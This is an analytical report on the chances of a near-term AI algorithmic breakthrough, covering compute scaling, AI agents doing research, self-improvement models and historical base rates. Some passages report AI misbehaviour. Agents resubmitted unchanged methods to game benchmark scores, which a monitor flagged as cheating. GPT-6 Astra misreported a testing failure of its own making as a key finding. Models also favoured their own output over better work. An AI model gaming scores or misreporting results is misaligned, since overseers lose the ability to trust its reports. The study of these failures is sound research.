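Patel and Han tested part of this account independently. They combined model designs and training datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changes to the model made training 3.7 times more efficient over the six years, while better data made it 12 times more efficient. Their oldest model was already a transformer, so the small gain from later designs agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' result. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data, and Patel and Han warn that the large gain from it may shrink in larger models.

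Forethought argues that even more than 88 percent of the gains may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Two other studies found that this gain grows with compute, but one estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the explanation plausible but doubts that such small experiments can support it. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the first version of the paper that reported them extrapolated as far as 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that come only from scaling up old inventions can't explain that improvement, but better data could.

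Barnett's results have had less scrutiny. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a paper from Barnett's own institute, accepts them and combines them with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Scher concludes that governments would find it practically impossible to detect a cluster large enough to develop many ideas, but that validating those ideas at scale takes much more compute and would be easier to detect. Scher also says it is not publicly known how far compute limits research at the frontier labs.

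### If compute growth slows

If most gains depend on scale, slower growth in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Labs would stop getting more out of the methods they already have, and researchers would find it harder to recognize new methods whose advantage appears only in larger models.

Forethought illustrates the first effect with figures from the original version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became 21,400 times more efficient when measured at compute levels that grew each year, a doubling about every seven months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became only 155 times more efficient, a doubling about every thirteen months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

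Part of measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute rather than from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if labs kept using the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer and only added compute, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who takes rapid efficiency gains as evidence that researchers keep finding new methods may therefore be counting the growth of compute twice.

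Past investment in compute would still help researchers discover new ideas during a slowdown. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would be easy to notice at today's scale because it would beat the LSTM by a wide margin.

### What large budgets buy

At the first stage, money pays for little besides the time of people who have ideas. Compute helps indirectly, because researchers at a lab that runs many experiments see failures and surprises that outsiders don't.

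At the second stage, a large budget pays for more tests and larger ones. In the interview with Shazeer, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean recommended trying 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, then scaling up the most promising. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search for pretraining methods that similarly trains candidates on small amounts of data first and fully trains only those that pass. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours, which would take eight chips a few weeks.

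A test at a thousandth of the scale of Grok 4's training run would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and 100,000 such tests would use as much compute as 100 full runs. In 2024, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for other research and development as for final training runs. At that ratio, a lab could run 4,000 tests at a thousandth of the final run's size, 30 at a tenth and two at full size, with nothing left for other work. It can therefore test thousands of ideas in small models but only a handful near full scale, so a method whose advantage appears only in larger models may lose many early comparisons and be dropped.

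Large budgets matter most in the last stage. Shazeer said that even automated research would not speed up the largest experiments, which a lab can run only one at a time. Dean replied that more hardware would help.

At the same prices, testing each of the fifty ideas in Patel's question at a hundredth of Grok 4's scale would cost about $10 million, or $500 million for all fifty, well within the $3 billion that Sutskever's company has raised. At Grok 4's full scale, a single test would cost about $1 billion, or half that with 8-bit numbers, so the company could afford three to six. Its funding may be enough to find a new method and make a convincing case for it. Sutskever concedes that building the very best system is easier with much more compute, so a small company's breakthrough might produce a jump only after a richer lab adopts it.

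## AI systems as additional researchers

AI systems now do part of the work of devising and testing new methods, so a lab can expand its search without hiring anyone. The gain depends on the number of agents, the quality of their ideas and the compute available to test them.

Funding can pay directly for AI agents and experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. The number of copies is about the same as the number of people doing AI software research. But if a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Running agents also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

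Good ideas are harder to buy because extra copies of the same model tend to generate the same ideas. A lab can also pay for longer reasoning, more attempts or a better model.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest public example comes from mathematics. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They proved that, under the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in finite time.

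OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. Staff launched groups of agents on all the open prize problems and gave different groups different versions of each question. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used the most useful insights from each group to guide the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

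If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, as many as 440 people work in a year. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so each agent-hour would have cost a few dollars. If each such effort cost $5 million, the $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on research and development compute this year would pay for 5,000 of them.

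The agents used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed, Scientific American reports. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about unpublished progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing a rumor that two of the prize problems had been solved. The effort is therefore strong evidence that agents can finish a very hard proof, but weaker evidence that they can choose a problem and find a new approach unaided.

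### Automated researchers and 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test closer to AI research. The failures are unwanted behaviors such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote the code, which then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result on several public benchmarks and disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

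For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The difference in the number of methods could alone explain much of this result. For each failure, the agents' winner was the best of about 150 methods, while people had submitted about four. If every method had been equally likely to win, an automated one would have won 97 percent of the time (150 out of 154). Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, not as a direct comparison between the two.

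The agents also cost less than the researchers. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues report, running five agents for 48 hours costs at most $960, and 150 half-hour tests add roughly $225 at $3 per chip-hour. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so four of them working for eight hours would cost $4,800.

Using more agents did not widen the search. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods were versions of one approach that builds on published work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a broader test of behavior, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy but much better on power seeking, another failure. Agents can evidently produce unusual ideas on request, but these aren't reliably better. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference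 to their results.

### Judging ideas and inventing methods

Good judgment saves research compute, because a lab that can recognize weak ideas doesn't have to test them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this skill with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs where the scores clearly differed and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

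As a rough illustration, suppose that 2 percent of ideas work, the success rate Noam Shazeer gave for brilliant ideas in machine learning, and that a lab tests one idea from each pair. If it chooses at random, it needs 50 tests on average to find an idea that works. With a judge who picks the working idea 60 percent of the time, it needs 42 tests, and with one who picks it 77 percent of the time, it needs 33. This assumes that the researchers' preferences are right about which ideas work, which *TASTE* does not test.

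Agents also have trouble turning a good research direction into a good experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. The models suggested promising directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of research communities and finds that agents fall short mainly in turning directions into concrete approaches.

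Newer models have improved, but not enough to work alone. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the requirements on average, up from 65 percent for its predecessor in October. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in an agent that must decide which ideas to test.

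The most direct evidence on breakthroughs is a test of whether agents can invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the gain, despite using thousands of dollars of GPU time. The test covered only one invention, and others might be easier to rediscover.

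AI systems may be able to learn judgment through training. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes an adviser model that learned to choose between directions partway through a task. With its advice, another agent's success rate rose from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists. A small model trained on those ratings predicted scientists' judgments up to 27 percent better than leading models. But the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, so training agents this way could make the search even more uniform.

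### From checkable answers to new training methods

When AI agents search for a proof, many attempts can make up for a low success rate, because a computer can check whether each proof is valid without training a model. If 9,999 agents fail and one succeeds, the lab has its proof and has lost only the cost of running the others.

Labs can partly check training methods too, by measuring a model's loss or benchmark scores. This is why agents did well in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these scores depend partly on luck. A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating, and most of these were methods an agent had resubmitted unchanged to try for a better score.

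Scale is a bigger obstacle, because a search that tests each method for half an hour on one chip could easily discard one like the transformer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder failures may appear only in tasks that last for days and may need many long runs to measure.

Agents could still speed up AI progress a great deal without making a breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most gains in training efficiency to many small improvements, which is the kind of work that agents already do well. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If they are right, automating small improvements would add much less.

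### When progress speeds itself up

If AI systems could do all AI research, better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would find still better methods. Forethought has modeled whether this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the one after takes 18, it lasts four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and each later one is shorter still. All the doublings together would then take eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would slow it before then.

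The general version depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before, because the work required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) while the number of AI researchers doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. If r is 0.7, it takes 35 percent longer. Even then, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. In the notation of Jones's idea production equation, r is λ/(1−φ).

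Forethought takes most of its estimates of r from Epoch AI, which compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth of research effort:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 percent range 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

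Forethought calculated the last figure itself, and it is the roughest: a typical improvement of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition, then raises the estimate because the data leave out new capabilities and most improvements made after training. Its best guess is between 1 and 4.

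The main objection is that computing power was growing in all these fields. More chips may have produced much of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers, and in Forethought's scenario the number of chips is fixed. Forethought replies that better methods reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

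Later evidence supports a cut of about that size. In the figures based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, training efficiency doubled about half as fast when compute was held fixed as when it grew. With the same researchers, that would roughly halve r. But the slower rate depends almost entirely on the transformer, so it is weak evidence about how often such inventions arrive.

Training time is another obstacle, because each new generation of models can take months to train. Forethought argues that labs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

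### Whether more labor can replace compute

Forethought's estimate depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) had assumed a value of 1 for compute and scientists in its main model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it for frontier labs. They combine research compute K and labor L into a single measure of research effort:

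effort = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The constant γ sets the weight of compute. The table shows how much research effort grows when a lab adds labor but no compute, if the two start with equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling however many agents a lab runs, so progress with fixed compute could accelerate only if φ were above 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is the same as Forethought's, that r is greater than 1.

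Whitfill and Wu studied how the ratio of compute to staff changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The labs used far more compute per employee, as one would expect if chips can replace people. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58.

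They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Each operation became cheaper, but the models grew so much that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Yet labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't use people instead. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

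Which version to use depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which can't be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

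*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these findings inconclusive and suggests that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ideas waiting for a test

Agents can make ideas easier to produce without making them easier to test, so the bottleneck in research can move from having ideas to testing them. In many sciences, tests depend on laboratory work that agents can't do, but in AI research, agents can run the experiments as long as they have chips.

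The cost of those chips varies enormously. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents cost at most about $6 per method and each test cost about $1.50, so running the agents was more expensive than testing their ideas. But a test at a hundredth of the scale of Grok 4's training run would cost about $10 million. At that price, more agents would mainly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, while better judgment would save a lot of money. Replacing the 60 percent judge in the earlier example with the 77 percent one would save nine tests, or about $90 million, for every idea that works.

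## How often large jumps have happened in AI

Forecasts of another breakthrough usually start from a count of earlier ones, but forecasters disagree about what to count. Lu and colleagues count three in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats the transformer and the large language model as one breakthrough, but adds chat training and reasoning. The two lists contain five candidates between them.

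| Candidate | Early version of the idea | Took effect | Delay | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1989, convolutional networks | 2012, AlexNet | 23 years | About three years ahead of a very short trend |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 years | Small at first, then growing with compute |
| Large language models | 2018, first GPT model | 2020, GPT-3 | 2 years | Sudden gains on some tests, mostly from scale |
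| Chat training | 2017, learning from human preferences | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years | Much more useful answers, but no earlier trend to compare |
| Reasoning models | 2022, chain-of-thought prompting | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | Under 3 years | One-off jump and a steeper trend |

### What followed each candidate

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4 percent. At the previous year's pace, that drop would have taken almost four years, so the result came about three years early. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary of AI Impacts' research, also puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of trend.

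The transformer's first results were less dramatic. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, scored from 0 to 100 by similarity to human translations, the best score rose from 20.7 in 2014 to 26.4 in May 2017. A month later the transformer scored 28.4, a gain equal to about one year's progress at the earlier pace. Its advantage became much larger only as labs trained bigger models.

GPT-3 produced sudden gains on some tests. On one that requires supplying the last word of a passage, it got 86 percent right after seeing a few examples, 18 percentage points above the previous record. But GPT-3 was a transformer with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so a forecaster who counts the transformer and large language models as separate jumps is counting much of the same advance twice.

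For chat training, developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This was a large gain in usefulness, but it is hard to say whether it was a jump in capability, because the data in Epoch AI's capability index begin in March 2022 and show no earlier trend for comparison.

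### Whether the transformer was one step or several

Researchers had developed most of the transformer's parts before 2017. Attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant words in a text, improved machine translation in 2014. Skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged and make deep networks easier to train, became standard after 2015. By 2016, researchers had used attention within a single text. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which combined these ideas with several new ones and removed the LSTM's word-by-word processing.

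The research behind the transformer took several steps over about three years. The transformer's measured effect looks more like a single step, because among the design changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the switch from the LSTM to the transformer had a benefit that clearly grew with compute. They compared complete designs, so their results don't show which part of the transformer made the difference. An LSTM with attention might have captured some of the gain.

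A forecaster who counts each component as a breakthrough gets a much higher rate, but each of those events is too small to raise AI progress above its trend on its own. Counting only the finished design gives a lower rate and makes the discovery look more sudden than it was.

### The delay from idea to jump

For the four candidates after AlexNet, the delay was two to five years. One reason is that engineers have to adapt a new method to existing chips and software, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of independent experts. The report concludes that if AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough to overcome its present limits, putting the breakthrough to use could take many years.

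*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a lab has enough training compute to use them. In that case, once a lab reaches its compute limit, even much better algorithms wouldn't raise capability until it got more chips.

Reasoning models give some support to Alexander's view that the next delay will be shorter, because developers built them from existing large models. A new network design, however, would need a new training run and probably new software.

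If the delay stays at two years or more, a jump before the end of 2029 will most likely come from an idea that someone already has or will have within about a year. Record spending can still help by scaling up such ideas quickly, but most of the new ideas it funds in 2028 and 2029 would come too late to produce a jump by then.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The best evidence for a jump concerns reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examines four measures:

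- Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks.
- The time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI agents. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- A mathematics index built from answers to individual questions, with allowance for how hard each question is.
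- An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula or method | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
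| Piecewise linear | One line, or two if the data favor a break | A change of pace at a date found by the software |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Faster or slower acceleration, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Growth that feeds on itself |
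| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite progress at a finite date |

A curve with more constants can nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the capability index, they first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. They then added one observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the test. The main score was the average error over the next six months. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies.

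On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For the time horizon, a line twice as steep means task length doubles in half the time. Going from doubling every eight months to doubling every four, for example, raises growth over a year from 2.8-fold to eightfold.

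The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in fields without such checks may not have sped up as much. Labs also began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written intermediate steps within the same few months, so Epoch AI cannot separate their effects or tell how much of the change came from a single idea.

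Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and the choice of curve affects forecasts. If progress jumped and then followed a steeper line, it would accelerate again only after another breakthrough, whereas exponential progress would keep speeding up without one.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast. It models the abilities of the base model and of reasoning separately, then multiplies them. It argues that gains from scaling base models had leveled off because of cost, and that gains from reasoning came just in time to keep the overall curve rising. It expects the gains from reasoning to level off too in the near future, after which progress would depend on another breakthrough. Two months later, however, the faster trend was still holding in Epoch AI's data.

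### A possible jump in 2026

Another jump may already have happened. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a November paper on AI and mathematics, reports a general feeling among mathematicians that AI reasoning went through a "phase transition" in the previous eight or nine months. In July 2025, its author was still joking to audiences that AI was about as good as the mathematician Terence Tao at age twelve.

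An impression like this is weak evidence, but some data exist. METR's *Q* (2026), a note published in August, looks for changes in the pace of public discoveries since January. It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, which are more efficient ways of doing a known task. The pace of discovery also depends on how many people use AI and what they use it for, so it can increase without a new method. If a new method did cause the change, no lab has publicly identified it.

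### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconducting. It calls an advance "large" if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and "robust" if it clearly departed from the trend. Ten events met both conditions, including the atomic bomb. Before it, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

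About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust jump, but such jumps occurred at an average rate of only 0.1 percent per trend per year. They accounted for 14 percent of the progress across all the trends. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. Reasoning models would not count as a ten-year jump either. Epoch AI's capability index gained 6 points a year without them, so a ten-year jump would be 60 points at once. Since September 2024 the trend has been steeper, at 14 points a year. By now that would have put the index about 18 points above the old trend, or three years ahead, not counting the one-off jump.

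The method can miss even very large changes in the rate of progress. When jet-powered cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164, yet no car was ever ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records. However, Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a sudden jump.

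Some jumps happened because a new technology had been improving unnoticed. Airplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so beat the fastest ships by the equivalent of 351 years of earlier progress. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first airplane, given enough range, would have beaten the ships by only about six years of progress. Anyone who followed the range and speed of airplanes could have seen the jump coming. A new AI method might similarly improve for years in small models before it overtakes the transformer.

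### Sudden gains on broad measures

Evidence from AI benchmarks also suggests that very large jumps are uncommon. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. Improvements shrank as records accumulated. In the paper's model, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first.

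The size of each improvement also varies randomly around a typical value. The estimated spread implies that about 1 improvement in 60 is at least ten times its typical size, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. However, the tail of the distribution is an assumption of the model, and the data end before the introduction of chat training and reasoning models.

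*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, likewise finds that ordinary scaling has tended not to produce sudden, large jumps on broad benchmarks. This is weak evidence about whether new methods could produce them. The paper also assumes that progress is smooth relative to compute, data and research effort, so capability could still jump if one of these inputs rose suddenly.

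The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* called sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms "rare", but did not rule them out. The newest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The 2026 edition considers everything from a standstill to rapid acceleration plausible by 2030 and finds little agreement on which is most likely.

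It also cites a pilot study that asked forecasters for the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among generalists with strong forecasting records. Such progress would be three times as fast as in the earlier period, which is the top of the range Epoch AI found for reasoning models in mathematics and programming.

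### From a count to a probability

The simplest forecast assumes that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, independently of one another. If the rate is r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

With three breakthroughs in 14 years, the rate r is 0.21 per year, and the expected number in three years is 0.64. The chance of none is e^(−0.64), or 53 percent, so the chance of at least one is 47 percent. At a rate of one breakthrough per decade, the chance of at least one in three years would be 26 percent.

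| What the forecaster counts | Breakthroughs | Years | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning models | 1 | 14 | 19% |
| Lu and colleagues' three, over the 36 years of their data | 3 | 36 | 22% |
| One per decade | 1 | 10 | 26% |
| Lu and colleagues' three without AlexNet | 2 | 14 | 35% |
| Lu and colleagues' three | 3 | 14 | 47% |
| All five candidates | 5 | 14 | 66% |

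Even with an agreed list, three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the chance between 12 and 85 percent. The formula also leaves out any effect of growing research effort on the rate.

### Biases in the count

The 14-year period begins with AlexNet, and counting it makes the rate look higher than it was. The fourth row of the table leaves AlexNet out because the period was chosen to start with that breakthrough. Starting in 1990 instead adds more than twenty years with no breakthrough on the list, which lowers the estimated chance by more than half.

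The list also reflects hindsight. People remember AlexNet and the transformer because so much later work built on them, and forget methods that seemed just as promising at the time. Fame is also a poor guide to measured effect. Penicillin produced no jump in AI Impacts' data on syphilis, and reasoning models, which have the clearest measured effect in AI, are missing from the list of three. Fields that are easy to measure attract attention as well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's warning that an earlier survey of progress in algorithms was probably "optimistic" because people notice fast-moving problems more.

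Lu and colleagues' list also mixes two kinds of date. It uses the year of discovery for the transformer and the year they took off for large language models. The 47 percent is therefore neither the chance of a new discovery nor the chance of a jump in capability. Discoveries have taken years to affect capability, so these two chances could differ considerably over only three years.

The events are also not independent. GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 all built on the transformer, so one discovery may have set off a run of advances. If breakthroughs come in clusters, the chance of another is higher than average during a run and lower between runs, and a forecaster cannot use the formula to determine whether 2026 falls within a run or between runs.

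A count made in hindsight can also be too low, because it can miss recent breakthroughs. In 2018, few people would have listed the transformer among AI's greatest breakthroughs, because the models that proved its importance did not exist yet. A method from 2025 or 2026 could be overlooked in the same way now, especially if the lab that found it has kept it secret.

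## Calculating the chance of a breakthrough from past effort

An estimate that assumes a constant rate of breakthroughs doesn't account for how long ago the last one came or how much effort has gone into finding the next. Lindy's law accounts for the time since the last breakthrough. Davidson's method for forecasting human-level AI counts failed attempts, which can be measured in years, research work or computing power. With either method, the estimated chance of a breakthrough depends mostly on what the forecaster counts.

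### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. *Lindy’s Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces it to the American journalist Albert Goldman, who came up with it about sixty years ago in commentary on television.

In May 2026, Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI on Astral Codex Ten. Some skeptics think that language models can never match human intelligence, so human-level AI needs a new paradigm and must be far off. Alexander replies that the new paradigm could come soon. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the law suggests that the next advance of that importance is about nine years away. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the wait would be about sixteen years.

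Nine and sixteen years are medians, the points at which the chance reaches 50 percent. To find the chance for a shorter period, assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one breakthrough and the next. If s years have passed since the last one, the next t years will bring nothing only if those s years make up less than s/(s + t) of the whole gap. Every fraction is equally likely, so the chance of no breakthrough is

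s / (s + t)

After nine years without a breakthrough, the chance of none in the next three is 9/12, which leaves a 25 percent chance of at least one. After sixteen years, the chance reaches 25 percent in a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks human-level AI needs another advance as large as deep learning should see a 25 percent chance of that advance within about five years. The formula also gives a 10 percent chance that the next advance as important as the transformer is more than 81 years away.

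The result depends heavily on which advance starts the clock. The table uses the dates on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Chat training (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% |

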